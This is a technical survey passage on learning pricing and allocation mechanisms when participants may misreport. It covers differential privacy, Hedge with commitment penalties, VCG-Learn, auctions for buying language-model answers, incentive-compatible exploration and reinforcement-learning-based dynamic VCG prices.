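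Recent work on learning prices mostly keeps the assumption that buyers are impatient. Huh and Kandasamy require all buyers' discount factors to stay below a known limit less than 1, and their regret bound grows as this limit approaches 1. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) assumes an impatient buyer and a seller who doesn't discount. *Dynamic Pricing of an Expiring Item under Strategic Buyers with Stochastic Arrival* (2025) assumes the opposite for goods such as event tickets, where buyers lose nothing by waiting and only the seller is under time pressure.

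## Can a mechanism learn from everyone while responding little to any one report?

A returning buyer lies because her report today changes her price tomorrow. The pricing rules in the previous section mostly keep that effect but make lying slow to work or expensive. A seller who learns from many participants can also weaken the effect itself by choosing prices that hardly depend on any single report. Computer scientists had already defined this property precisely, as differential privacy, to protect people whose records are in a database.

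### Privacy as a limit on influence

A mechanism is ε-differentially private if changing one participant's report changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. For small ε, this factor is about 1 + ε. With ε = 0.01, changing one report can move an outcome's probability from 20% to no lower than 19.8% and no higher than 20.2%.

McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that this also limits what anyone can gain by lying. Suppose outcome s is worth u(s) to a participant, where u(s) lies between 0 and 1. Then

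Σ Pr(s | lie) · u(s) ≤ e^ε · Σ Pr(s | truth) · u(s).

The sum on the right is at most 1, so she gains at most e^ε − 1 on average by lying, which is less than 2ε if ε is below 1. This holds for any preferences and any reports by the others. By the same argument, if ten participants lie together, the factor is at most e^(10ε), so with ε = 0.01 each of them gains at most about 0.105.

Their exponential mechanism chooses a good outcome privately by making each outcome's probability proportional to an exponential of its score. Suppose a seller of a digital good must choose between prices of 0.5 and 1. Of her 1,000 buyers, 450 value the good at 1.2 and the rest at 0.7, so a price of 0.5 would earn 500 and a price of 1 would earn 450. Because one report changes either total by at most 1, choosing each price with probability proportional to e^(ε · revenue/2) is ε-differentially private. With ε =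 0.1, the seller is e^2.5 ≈ 12 times as likely to choose 0.5 as 1, so she chooses 0.5 about 92% of the time. With 10,000 buyers in the same proportions, she would almost never choose 1.

The weakness is that buyers can still gain a little by lying. If a buyer who values the good at 1.2 claims 0.7, the chance of the lower price rises from 92.4% to 92.8%, and she loses nothing by lying. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) uses a similar market to show that understating can be a dominant strategy under a private mechanism. If all the buyers value the good at 1.2 and all of them understate, the seller will probably charge 0.5 and earn half of what she could. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) raises the more general objection that privacy makes the gain from telling the truth as small as the gain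 from lying.

### Adding a small chance of a penalty

Nissim and colleagues solve this by occasionally running a second mechanism, the commitment mechanism, which picks a price at random without using the reports. Each buyer must then buy if she reported a value above the price, and cannot buy if she reported one below it. Suppose a buyer values the good at 1.2 but reports 0.7. If the price is 1, she cannot buy and misses a gain of 0.2. If the mechanism is equally likely to pick 1 or another price at which her lie makes no difference, the lie costs her 0.1 on average.

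If the seller runs the commitment mechanism with probability q and the private one otherwise, honesty is strictly dominant when q · 0.1 is at least 2ε. With ε = 0.001, q = 2% is enough. Such a small ε makes the private mechanism less accurate, but with a million buyers in the same proportions it would still almost always find the better price. In general, the average loss per participant shrinks as √(ln n / n) for n participants. The method doesn't need payments, so Nissim and colleagues also use it to decide where to build public facilities.

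The penalty doesn't work without privacy. Suppose each of n buyers values a good at either 1/n or slightly more than 1, and the seller charges 1 if any buyer reports the high value. If everyone else reports 1/n, a buyer with the high value gains almost 1 by also reporting 1/n, while reporting honestly would raise the price to 1 and leave her almost nothing. A rare penalty can't outweigh that difference, so everyone reporting 1/n is an equilibrium.

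### Private learning in repeated auctions

Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, apply both ideas to a seller who meets one bidder a day from a large pool. Each bidder either takes part at most τ times or discounts later rounds. With a small probability α, the seller picks a random price from a grid with steps of α. A bid more than 2α away from the bidder's true value costs her at least α³/2 on average, because the random price may fall between her bid and her value. On other days, the seller adds random noise to the revenue each price would have earned so far and posts the price with the highest noisy total.

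The noise has to hide each bid but leave the totals accurate enough to learn from. A bid from the first day counts toward every later total, so protecting T totals separately would take noise of order √T/ε. The seller instead stores noisy sums for blocks of days and adds up the blocks she needs. The total for the first 14 days, for example, combines days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. With a million days, each bid enters only about 20 blocks, and the noise needed grows with log T instead of √T.

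Privacy alone is not enough, because later bidders react to prices. If one bid changes tomorrow's price, it may also change tomorrow's bid, and then the seller's data differ in more than one entry. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that bidders see only their own past rounds. Today's bid then cannot directly affect other bidders' strategies, and it influences the future only through the noisy sums. In equilibrium every bid is within 2α of the bidder's value, and revenue regret against the best fixed price is about τ^(1/4) · T^(3/4). They state essentially the same bound for a seller who sees only whether each item sold. With several bidders a day, a bid can also affect what rivals win and pay that day, so the seller needs many copies of the good to hide the bid's effect.

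Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction is harder to learn than a single price because it needs the whole distribution of values for each group of bidders. In *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees*, Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues (2019) learn it by keeping a noisy histogram of each group's past bids and running the auction as if the histograms were the true distributions. If nobody takes part more than k times and values are at most v, a bidder can gain only about 2kvε by lying when the others are honest. With k = 100 and ε = 0.0001, that is 2% of v. Abernethy and colleagues also design an auction with an exact equilibrium in which all bids are close to the true values. This requires hiding each bid's effect on the other bidders' results as well, and assuming that bidders change their behavior only a little from round to round.

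### Hedge and the commitment mechanism

Huh and Kandasamy extend the approach beyond auctions. Their designer has N mechanisms, each truthful in a single round, and wants to do nearly as well as the best of them on any objective she can score between −1 and 1. She picks each round's mechanism by lottery. With probability 1 − λ, she runs one recommended by an algorithm called Hedge, and with probability λ, she runs a commitment mechanism. Participants see the lottery before they report.

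Hedge is a standard algorithm for a learner who finds out after each round how every option would have done, including those she did not choose. It picks each option with probability proportional to

e^(η · the option's total score so far).

If η is 0.01 and one option leads another by 100 points, Hedge is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the leading one. A larger η makes Hedge follow the leader more quickly but makes Hedge easier to mislead. Ignoring constants, its regret over T rounds with N options is at most ηT + (log N)/η, which is of order √(T log N) for the best η.

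Hedge has the same formula as the exponential mechanism, with past rounds as the data. Changing one report changes each total score by at most 2, so the choice in any one round is 4η-differentially private. This guarantee is weaker than the usual one for repeated choices, which requires the whole sequence of T choices to be private. An early report affects every later choice, and those small effects can add up over a million rounds. Algorithms that meet the stronger definition typically perform worse, while Hedge meets the weaker one without any change.

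The weaker condition is enough because a participant's future gain is also a sum over rounds. With utilities between −1 and 1, changing one past report changes her expected utility in any later round by at most 16η. Let L be her long-sightedness, as defined in the previous section, which is at most the number of rounds she takes part in and at most her remaining horizon. One lie can then gain her at most 16ηL in later rounds. If a lie lowers her utility by at least β under the commitment mechanism, it lowers her utility by at least λβ on average in the round where she tells it.

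To prove that honesty is an equilibrium, Huh and Kandasamy assume that everyone else is honest and work backwards from a participant's last lie:

1. Take any plan that includes lies, and replace only the last lie with the truth.
2. In that round, the recommended mechanism gives her no less than before, because it is truthful in a single round, and she avoids an average penalty of λβ.
3. In later rounds, she and everyone else report the same as before. The data differ in only one report, so she loses at most 16ηL.
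4. If λβ is at least 16ηL, the new plan is at least as good as the old one. The same argument then removes the lie before it, and so on until none are left.

Honest participants do not react to past outcomes, so changing one participant's report never changes anyone else's. The proof therefore works even if all past reports are public, which is an advantage over the auctions of Huang and colleagues and of Abernethy and colleagues.

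### Placing two clinics

Suppose a town places two mobile clinics each day at any of 11 points on a street, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Two residents live at 0, one at 0.4 and one at 1. The town wants to minimize the average distance to the nearest clinic, and places tomorrow's clinics where they would have best served today's reports. If everyone is honest, the clinics go to 0 and 1, and the resident at 0.4 travels 0.4. If she reports 0.6, one clinic stays at 0, but any position from 0.6 to 1 is equally good for the other, so it may end up at 0.6, only 0.2 from her home.

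The commitment mechanism puts the clinics at two neighboring points chosen at random and lets each resident use only the clinic nearest to her reported location. With probability 1/10, the clinics are at 0.4 and 0.5. The resident who lives at 0.4 but reported 0.6 must then use the clinic at 0.5 and loses 0.1, so she loses at least 0.01 on average by lying. The same bound holds for any lie by any resident, so β is at least 0.01, or 1/m² with m steps.

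There are 11 × 11 = 121 ways to place the clinics, and Hedge keeps a weight for each. The proof of Huh and Kandasamy bounds regret, measured in the town's objective when everyone is honest, by

4ηT + (log N)/η + 2λT.

The smallest λ that keeps residents honest is 16ηL/β. Setting η to about 1/√(LT) gives regret of order (log N + 1/β) · √(LT). If long-sightedness L grows with the length of the run T as T^h, regret grows as T^((1+h)/2), which is T^(1/2) when L stays fixed and T^(3/4) when L grows as T^(1/2).

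The constants are large, however. With L = 100 and the best choice of η, the bound falls to 0.05 per round only after about 2.5 billion rounds. By then the town uses the commitment mechanism in about 1.25% of rounds, and a resident who lies loses at least 0.000125 and gains at most that much. A large ad exchange runs that many auctions in a few days, but a town that moves its clinics once a day will never reach that many rounds. The bound covers the worst case, so actual losses may be smaller, but the guarantee that residents report honestly holds only if Hedge learns this slowly or the penalty is more frequent.

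Because the bound depends on N only through log N, the method can learn many parameters at once. Huh and Kandasamy also apply it to a VCG auction of permits with a separate reserve price for each of n firms. With ten firms and 11 possible prices, N is about 26 billion combinations, but log N is only about 24. The auctioneer would still have to track all 26 billion weights, unless she found a shortcut.

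### What the guarantee requires

As h approaches 1, the regret bound becomes proportional to T. Huh and Kandasamy adapt the lower bound of Amin and colleagues to show that linear regret is unavoidable in posted pricing with a fully patient buyer. The designer must also know an upper limit on L in advance. If participants are more patient than she assumed, the penalty may be too small to deter them from misreporting.

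The designer also needs a suitable penalty and must be able to enforce it, for example by turning a resident away from the nearest clinic. With a finer grid, neighboring reports become harder to tell apart and β shrinks, so Huh and Kandasamy consider only discrete types. With continuous types, they expect only approximate truthfulness.

Honesty is a best response only if the others are honest. The proof fails if another participant's reports depend on past outcomes, and it does not rule out other equilibria in which people lie. Huang and colleagues cover every equilibrium of their single-price auction, but guarantee only that bids are close to the truth. According to Huh and Kandasamy, the earlier analysis would also give T^((1+h)/2) if values were discrete, so their advance is exact truthfulness and wider scope more than faster learning.

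To run Hedge, the learner must also know how every mechanism on the list would have performed. The town can work this out from residents' reports, but a pay-per-click auctioneer never sees the clicks on ads she did not show. Bandit algorithms usually compensate for missing results by dividing each observed result by the probability of observing it. This magnifies the influence of a single report, especially for options the learner seldom tries, so the learner must add more noise to hide that influence. Huang and colleagues handle this for a single posted price, but no published work appears to extend Huh and Kandasamy's general method to bandit feedback.

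## What if participants learn their own values or costs only by taking part?

So far, we have assumed that participants know their own values or costs. But a company that rents computing power may not know what a faster service is worth until it sees whether the extra speed increases sales. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) studies a seller whose customers report after each round how much they benefited from what they received. The seller uses these reports to choose and price later allocations, so customers don't have to bid on services they have never tried. However, customers can lie in every round, and the seller may overcharge them while it is still learning.

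### Regret for each party

The seller tries to match what VCG would do if every customer's average benefit were known. Suppose customers A and B compete for one server in each round, and the server is worth 0.9 on average to A and 0.5 to B. VCG would always give the server to A and charge her 0.5, the value that B misses out on. A would gain 0.4 per round and the seller would earn 0.5. Each party's regret is how far it falls short of these amounts.

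| What the seller does in a round | Welfare regret | A's regret | B's regret | Seller's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves A and charges 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serves A and charges 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Serves B free of charge | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The last three columns add up to the welfare regret because payments cancel out. A seller can therefore have low welfare regret and still treat one side badly. To rule this out, Kandasamy and colleagues define VCG regret as the largest of three numbers: the seller's regret, the customers' combined regret, and the welfare regret multiplied by the number of customers, n. They prove that, even if every customer is honest, the worst-case VCG regret is at least (n − 1)^(4/3) · T^(2/3) / 50 for long enough runs.

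In the example, this loss comes from errors in A's price. Over a million rounds, UCB would stop serving B after about 170 tries, which is enough to learn that A should have the server. But A's price is B's value, and 170 observations determine that value only to within about 0.08. If the seller keeps using this estimate, the error can add up to about 76,000, which A overpays if the price is too high and the seller loses if it is too low.

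The seller can make the price more accurate only by serving B more often. As with explore-then-commit, the best compromise is to serve B in about T^(2/3) rounds, or 10,000 here. The seller then gives up 4,000 in welfare, and the pricing error totals about 10,000, ignoring constants. In general, a customer's VCG price depends on the outcome that would be best without her, and the seller might have no other reason to try that outcome.

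The limit here comes from statistical error in the prices, not from lying. In pay-per-click auctions, the obstacle is that the payments that keep advertisers honest can depend on clicks the auctioneer never sees. If the seller cared only about welfare and customers were honest, UCB would achieve regret of about T^(1/2). The random rebates of Babaioff and colleagues also achieve that rate for welfare, but they do not bound the regret of the auctioneer or of individual advertisers.

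### VCG-Learn

Kandasamy and colleagues' algorithm, VCG-Learn, alternates between exploration and ordinary rounds. In each exploration phase, every customer tries every possible allocation for free, which takes K rounds. The seller then chooses outcomes and charges estimated VCG prices for about (5/6) · K · √q rounds, where q is the number of exploration phases so far. In the example, K is 2, so 16 ordinary rounds follow the 100th exploration phase and 158 follow the 9,000th. Over a million rounds, exploration takes about 18,500. The seller does not need to know in advance how long the run will be.

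If the seller learns only from reports made in exploration phases, a customer can't gain anything from what she reports in other rounds. Whatever the other customers do, no strategy can gain her more than about K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) on average over the whole run. An honest customer can lose about as much, because the seller may overestimate what a service is worth to her and charge more than that.

If the seller uses every report, it soon corrects such a mistake, because it keeps getting reports on the service the customer receives. But every report can then influence later outcomes, so the guarantee against lying is weaker.

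| | Exploration reports only | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| Most a customer can gain by lying | K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), whatever others do | n · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), if others' reports for each allocation come from a fixed distribution |
| Most an honest customer can lose | K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | (S · T)^(1/2), with S possible allocations per customer |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, which are large. In the example, with benefits between 0 and 1 and exploration reports only, the proved limit on the gain from lying is still about 0.24 per round after a million rounds and about 0.03 after a billion. Actual gains may be much smaller, since a customer who doesn't know her own values will struggle to find the best lie.

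The seller must also decide who bears the uncertainty in prices. Suppose it knows only that B's value lies between 0.48 and 0.52. It can charge A 0.48, which favours customers, or 0.52, which favours itself. The table applies to prices that favour customers. With prices that favour the seller, an honest customer's possible loss is n times as large. Prices that favour customers can be negative, so the seller may pay B a little in rounds when she gets nothing.

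A customer who already knows her values can submit them once at the start. If the seller uses only exploration reports, honesty is then exactly optimal for her, and she never loses money when prices favour customers.

Kandasamy and colleagues simulated ten honest customers competing for one item over 3,000 rounds. The seller and the customers they plotted all had lower regret when the mechanism used all reports instead of only those from exploration. The nine customers who would never win under VCG did better than they would have under it, because they got the item free during exploration.

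### Reporting preferences instead of amounts

Some participants can't state their value or cost as a number even after taking part. A household may not know what a colder living room costs it in money, but it can say which of two heating schedules it prefers. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, combine such comparisons with VCG payments. They assume that each household's cost is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the household is more likely to pick the lower-cost option when the difference in cost is larger. For example, if one option costs it 1 unit less, it picks that option 73% of the time.

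The planner needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different comparisons, which it repeats to average out the noise. With K comparisons per household, the gain from lying and the possible loss from honesty are both of order d/√K, up to logarithmic factors. Under a schedule like VCG-Learn's, their totals over T rounds grow as T^(2/3), as does welfare regret.

Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a simulated electricity market where households reduce their heating or cooling on request. After 1,000 comparisons, a household gained at most 0.03 by exaggerating or understating its costs. When the planner instead paid households their estimated costs, a household gained as much as 0.22 by exaggerating. Landolt and colleagues tried only four false reports, each shifting all the household's cost weights by the same amount.

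### Buying answers from language models

Companies that run language models face the same uncertainty when they sell answers, because their cost for a query depends on the answer's length, which varies from task to task. In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) design a platform that buys answers for a user with many similar queries. Providers currently charge a fixed price per token (a short piece of text). Suppose two equally good providers charge $0.06 and $0.07 per token while their costs are $0.01 and $0.04. The user pays $0.06, but if the providers competed for her task, the one with the lower cost would have to reduce its price to about $0.04.

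The platform has to learn which providers are good enough, while the providers learn their own costs. Before each query, every provider submits a bid. The platform then proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps every provider whose quality might still meet the user's minimum. Quality is the average score of a provider's answers, and the platform adds a confidence margin to it, as in UCB.
2. If any of these providers has served too few queries so far, the platform picks one of them at random and pays it the highest possible cost of a query. The required number rises over time, but more slowly than the total number of queries.
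3. Otherwise, it subtracts an allowance from each bid, which is larger for providers it has tried less often, and picks the lowest result.
4. It pays the winner the highest bid that would still have won, up to the highest possible cost.

Suppose A bids 43 with an allowance of 2, and B bids 51 with an allowance of 6. Their adjusted bids are 41 and 45, so A wins and receives 47. As the platform gains experience with both providers, the allowances shrink and A's payment approaches B's bid of 51.

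Rontogiannis and colleagues show that a provider should bid its current estimate of its average cost. For a single query, the reasoning is the same as in a second-price auction. Over many queries, winning also affects later rounds, so they assume that providers don't know how many queries remain and judge each strategy by its worst case. Future gains then don't count, because the current query could be the last. This is close to assuming that providers ignore the future. But Rontogiannis and colleagues also prove that if the other providers bid their cost estimates, even a provider that knows the number of queries can gain only a vanishing amount per query by bidding differently.

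If all providers bid this way, the cheapest qualified one eventually serves nearly every query, with high probability. The average payment approaches the second-lowest average cost among qualified providers. With the best exploration schedule, the average gap shrinks as T^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, so the total gap over T queries grows as T^(2/3). The reason resembles the one behind VCG-Learn's lower bound. The price depends on the runner-up's cost, which the runner-up can learn only by serving queries that the winner would have served more cheaply.

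Their experiments used recorded answers from small Llama and Qwen models on two sets of questions, with 70,000 simulated queries in each run. They assumed that listed prices were 25% above cost. The table shows results for the last pass through each set, averaged over 30 runs.

| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Providers, of which qualified | 9, of which 3 | 4, of which 2 |
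| Minimum share of correct answers | 76.4% | 14.5% |
| Queries served by the cheapest qualified provider | 96% | 97% |
| Average payment compared with that provider's listed price | 51% higher | 10% lower |

The user saved money on the science questions because the two qualified providers had similar costs, about 43 and 51 millionths of a dollar per query. On the mathematics questions, the cheapest qualified provider had a large cost advantage, and a second-price rule lets the winner keep all of it. The user would have done better by paying the listed price, and her payments were still rising towards a level about 71% above it.

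The platform learned slowly. The best provider became the most frequently chosen only after about 10,000 mathematics queries and 30,000 science queries. One science provider fell 3.7 percentage points short of the minimum quality, and the platform needed about 11,000 queries to exclude it. The user pays for all this exploration. The simulated providers followed the recommended bidding rule, so these results don't show how real companies would bid. Rontogiannis and colleagues note that providers might collude, since each one's payment depends on the others' bids.

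Other designs let providers report what they already know or believe they know. In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026), each seller reports the surplus it expects to create, which is the value of its expected quality minus its cost. Honest reporting is optimal given the seller's own beliefs. A seller that misjudges its quality could gain from a different report, but only in proportion to its error.

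In *Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, Patra, Damle and colleagues (2026) assume that providers know their costs and that the platform learns which model is best for each kind of query. They adapt Babaioff and colleagues' random rebates from selling to buying, and state that the resulting mechanism is truthful with any monotone allocation rule. They also propose a learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than T.

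Chen and colleagues measure regret against a benchmark that uses virtual costs, as in Myerson's theory of optimal auctions. A provider's virtual cost is its actual cost plus an allowance for the profits the buyer must leave to cheaper providers so that they report their costs truthfully. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual cost is twice the actual cost. A provider with a cost of 0.5 whose answer is worth 0.9 would create a surplus of 0.4, but its virtual cost is 1, so the benchmark excludes it. They therefore argue that low regret against this benchmark doesn't mean low losses in welfare or in the buyer's actual surplus.

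Chen and colleagues also identify two gaps in the proof that Patra and colleagues' learning rule is truthful. First, the proof assumes that bids don't affect the platform's quality estimates, but bids affect which providers remain under consideration, and the platform explores only those. NewCB avoids this problem with its fixed rotation. Second, if one provider's virtual cost falls, the best score may rise and other providers may drop out of consideration, so the proof needs a weaker claim about how the set of remaining providers changes. According to Chen and colleagues, the rule may still be approximately truthful, but the current proof doesn't establish exact truthfulness. The preprint by Patra and colleagues dates from February 2026, before this criticism, and lists no later version.

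### When a platform can only recommend

Some platforms can neither assign options nor charge for them. A navigation app can suggest a route, but the driver decides whether to take it. She wants the best route today and gains nothing by testing one for later drivers. If she ignores the suggestion, the app gets no data on that route.

The app's advantage is that it has data on earlier drivers' experiences and she doesn't. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) traces the study of this problem to Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2013), who considered two options with fixed but unknown rewards. Suppose route 1's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while route 2's is 1 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise. The first driver takes route 1, which is better on average. If the app published her experience, the second driver would try route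 2 only if route 1 had a quality below 0.3. If route 1's quality were 0.5, nobody would ever try route 2, even though it might be twice as good.

Suppose the app instead keeps the result private and recommends route 2 to the second driver whenever route 1 scored below 0.6. From the recommendation, she learns only that route 1's quality is between 0 and 0.6. Its expected quality is therefore 0.3, the same as route 2's, so she has no reason to refuse.

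The third driver has more reason to follow a recommendation of route 2, because the app may already have data showing that it is good. The app can therefore explore with her if route 1 scored between 0.6 and about 0.88. With the fourth driver, it can explore in all remaining cases. The drivers know that the app sometimes experiments, but they can't tell when.

*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) extends this idea to a method that makes any bandit algorithm's recommendations worth following, while increasing the algorithm's regret by only a constant factor. The method hides each exploratory recommendation among many that reflect the best current knowledge. Exploration adds less regret here than in a truthful pay-per-click auction, partly because users have no private values to misreport.

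However, the platform must know a lot about users' beliefs. The basic model assumes that all users have the same beliefs about the options, that the platform knows these beliefs, and that average rewards never change. A variant requires less, but the platform still has to know, for instance, how users rank the options before they get any recommendation.

Ramalingam and colleagues remove most of these requirements by using swap regret. For each option, swap regret measures how much more the best single alternative would have earned in the rounds when the platform recommended that option. Suppose an app recommends route 2 to 2,000 of 10,000 drivers. Those 2,000 drivers get an average reward of 0.60, but would have averaged 0.61 on route 1. A driver who is recommended route 2, and is equally likely to be any of the 10,000, would gain only 0.01 on average by switching. Low swap regret therefore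 gives her a reason to follow the recommendation, whatever she believes about the routes.

This argument requires users to be unsure of their place in the sequence. They may know it roughly, and their beliefs about it may differ, if the platform's algorithm keeps regret low over every sufficiently long stretch of rounds. Their uncertainty must cover clearly more than √T places, where T is the number of users, so a sequence of a million users requires clearly more than 1,000 places. Rewards may change over time, but users must expect them to change slowly. Following recommendations is then an approximate equilibrium, which is weaker than the earlier guarantee that following is best for each user if everyone before her has done so.

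The approximation can be poor for options that the platform seldom recommends, because overall regret can be low even when losses in a few rounds are large. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore assume that users give every option some chance of being clearly the best. Suppose users think each option has a 10% chance of beating all the others by at least 0.2, and average swap regret is 0.01 per round. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, their formula limits the gain from ignoring a recommendation to about 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2) = 0.5, which is a weak guarantee when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Reducing average swap regret to 0.001 would lower the limit to about 0.05.

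## What does reinforcement learning add when an allocation changes the later market?

The mechanisms so far learn about a market that their own allocations don't change. But when a workshop rents out a machine, a heavy job today can wear it down for tomorrow's customers. The workshop then has to plan ahead and charge each customer for the harm she does to other customers, both today and later. Economists and computer scientists first worked out such prices for sellers that know how the market will change, and reinforcement learning can estimate them without that knowledge.

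### Prices when the seller knows the model

In *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, Parkes and Singh (2003) treat the seller's problem as a Markov decision process. In one of their examples, a café allocates a few WiFi channels to customers who come and go. The state is the full history of who arrived, what they reported and what they got. The café knows how often customers arrive and how their values vary, so it can use dynamic programming to compute the policy with the highest expected total value.

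A customer pays her reported value minus what her arrival adds to the expected total value. Suppose a ten-minute connection is worth $0.50 to her, and her arrival raises the expected total from $3.00 to $3.20. She adds $0.20, so she pays $0.30, which is the loss the café expects her to cause other customers. As under ordinary VCG, her net gain equals the value she adds, which gives her a reason to report honestly.

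Honesty is only an equilibrium here, so it is sure to be a customer's best choice only if the others are honest too. If they lie, the café's model is wrong and its policy may be poor, and a customer might gain from a lie that improves the policy. Customers can also lie about when they arrive. Parkes and Singh show that the café must be able to put off a decision, because otherwise a patient customer might gain by hiding until a better moment. They also require that an extra participant never lowers the expected total value, because one who did might have to pay more than she gains. This condition holds for WiFi, where the café can ignore a customer, but it can fail for a robot that blocks other robots.

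*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) studies participants who receive new private information over time. The mechanism's payments leave each participant with a net payoff equal to her marginal contribution to total welfare. No participant then ever gains by leaving early, and honest reporting is best after every history, whatever the others currently know, as long as they report honestly too.

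However, the mechanism can run at a loss. *Dynamic mechanism design* (2021) gives an example with a buyer and a seller whose values change from period to period. If the item is worth 8 to the buyer and 5 to the seller, they trade and the mechanism loses 3, the same kind of shortfall as in bilateral trade. The paper adds lump-sum participation fees to address the loss.

### A price made of two value functions

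Learning algorithms mostly aim at a simpler version, in which each participant pays one price for a whole sequence of allocations. Let V₋ᵢ(π) be the expected total value of policy π to everyone except participant i. If π* is the best policy for everyone and π₋ᵢ is the best policy for a market without i, she pays

pᵢ = V₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − V₋ᵢ(π*).

Suppose two customers, A and B, want to use a workshop's machine, which has time for two jobs before its next service. A's job wears the machine, but B's doesn't.

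| State of the machine | Value of A's job | Value of B's job |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 10 | 6 |
| Worn | 2 | 1 |

A workshop that held a separate second-price auction for each job would sell both to A, creating a total value of 10 + 2 = 12. The best possible plan is to serve B first and then A, which creates 6 + 10 = 16.

Without A, the workshop would serve B twice, for a value of 12. With A present, B gets only 6, so A pays the difference, 6. Without B, the workshop would serve A twice, also for a value of 12. With B present, A gets 10, so B pays 2. Each customer's net gain is 4, which is the total value of 16 minus the 12 that the other would have had alone. Reporting truthfully is again a dominant strategy if both customers report all their values at the start and the workshop knows how jobs wear the machine.

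### Learning from policies the seller would never run

A workshop that doesn't know these values can learn the best plan fairly easily, but B's price is harder to learn because it depends on what A's job is worth on a worn machine. Under the best plan, the machine becomes worn only at the end, just before its service, so the workshop never observes that value. B would owe 0 if A's job on a worn machine were worth 0, and 5 if it were worth 5, but the best plan would be the same in both cases.

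VCG-Learn, the algorithm from the previous section, deals with a similar problem by trying every allocation equally often. This isn't enough in a changing market, because some states arise only after a particular series of allocations. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't help either, because it stops exploring policies once they look worse than the best one.

Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, solve this with reward-free exploration. In their model, whose journal version appeared in 2024, each of T rounds consists of H steps and begins in the same state. Only the seller takes actions. Their algorithm works as follows:

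1. For the first N rounds, the seller ignores what participants gain when it chooses actions. It instead gives itself an artificial reward for reaching situations it knows little about, and records everyone's reported gains along the way.
2. It uses these records to compute an optimistic estimate of the best policy, and runs that policy from then on.
3. For each participant, it computes what the best policy without her would be worth to the others, and subtracts what the others get under the policy it runs. The result is her price.

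In the workshop, the seller knows little about worn machines, so the artificial reward would sometimes lead it to serve A twice, even though this is never the best plan. Participants can't steer this exploration by lying, because the seller's choices in the first phase don't depend on their reports.

Like VCG-Learn, the algorithm can set uncertain prices in favour of either the seller or the participants. Total welfare is the same either way.

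The best N is about T^(2/3), as with explore-then-commit, and the regrets in welfare, the seller's income and each participant's net gain all grow as T^(2/3). Lyu and colleagues also consider a seller that keeps learning after the exploration phase. This reduces the welfare lost after that phase to about T^(1/2), but the welfare lost during exploration still grows as T^(2/3).

They prove that no algorithm can make all these regrets grow more slowly than T^(2/3), even if everyone is honest. The obstacle is again the regret incurred in measuring prices accurately. The upper and lower bounds match only in their dependence on T. If the number of steps per round doubles, the main term of the upper bound becomes eight times as large, while the T^(2/3) term of the lower bound grows by a factor of only 1.6. With ten steps per round and a million rounds, the upper bound allows an average loss of about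 10 per round, even before counting some further factors. This guarantees very little, since a participant can gain at most 1 per step, or 10 per round.

Lyu and colleagues call their mechanism "asymptotically truthful", meaning that a participant's total gain from lying grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, even if others lie. Her average gain per round therefore shrinks to zero, but her total gain may keep growing. For example, a gain of 10,000 over a million rounds and 1,000,000 over a billion would be consistent with the definition. They also assume that a liar replaces her true values with another fixed set, which leaves out a participant who changes her lies in response to prices.

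### Learning from stored data

A seller may have years of records but not want to experiment on its customers. For this case, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimism meets VCG*, estimate the same prices from stored data alone.

Without experiments, the seller can't correct a mistaken belief by testing it, so optimism becomes risky. Suppose that in the records one policy earned 16 per round, give or take 0.1, and another earned 18, give or take 6. The second margin is wider because the workshop tried that policy only a few times. A seller using UCB would try the second policy and soon learn its true value. A seller that must commit to one policy does better to compare the lowest plausible values, 15.9 and 12, and choose the first policy. Researchers call this principle pessimism.

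Pessimism alone is not enough to set prices, because a participant's price is the difference between an estimate of what the others would get without her and an estimate of what they get with her. To avoid overcharging her, the seller must use a low value for the first estimate and a high value for the second. To protect its own income, it must do the reverse. *Pessimism meets VCG* suggests that a seller of public goods should bear the uncertainty itself, while a profit-maximising company would prefer its customers to bear it.

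The accuracy of the results depends on coverage, meaning how well the records represent the policies the seller needs to evaluate. The paper measures coverage by the ratio of the estimation error under such a policy to the error under the policy that produced the data. If a policy always leads to a situation that makes up only 1% of the records, this ratio can be as high as 100. The error bound grows with the square root of the ratio, so a ratio of 100 makes the bound ten times as large as a ratio of 1. With good coverage, the error shrinks as K^(−1/3) for K recorded rounds, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

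A market that has always been run well can therefore leave poor data for pricing. If the workshop's previous owner always served B and then A, the records are ideal for confirming that plan but contain nothing about worn machines. The new owner could allocate the machine well but would know only that B's price lies between 0 and 6. The upper limit is 6 because serving A twice would be the better plan if A's job on a worn machine were worth more than that.

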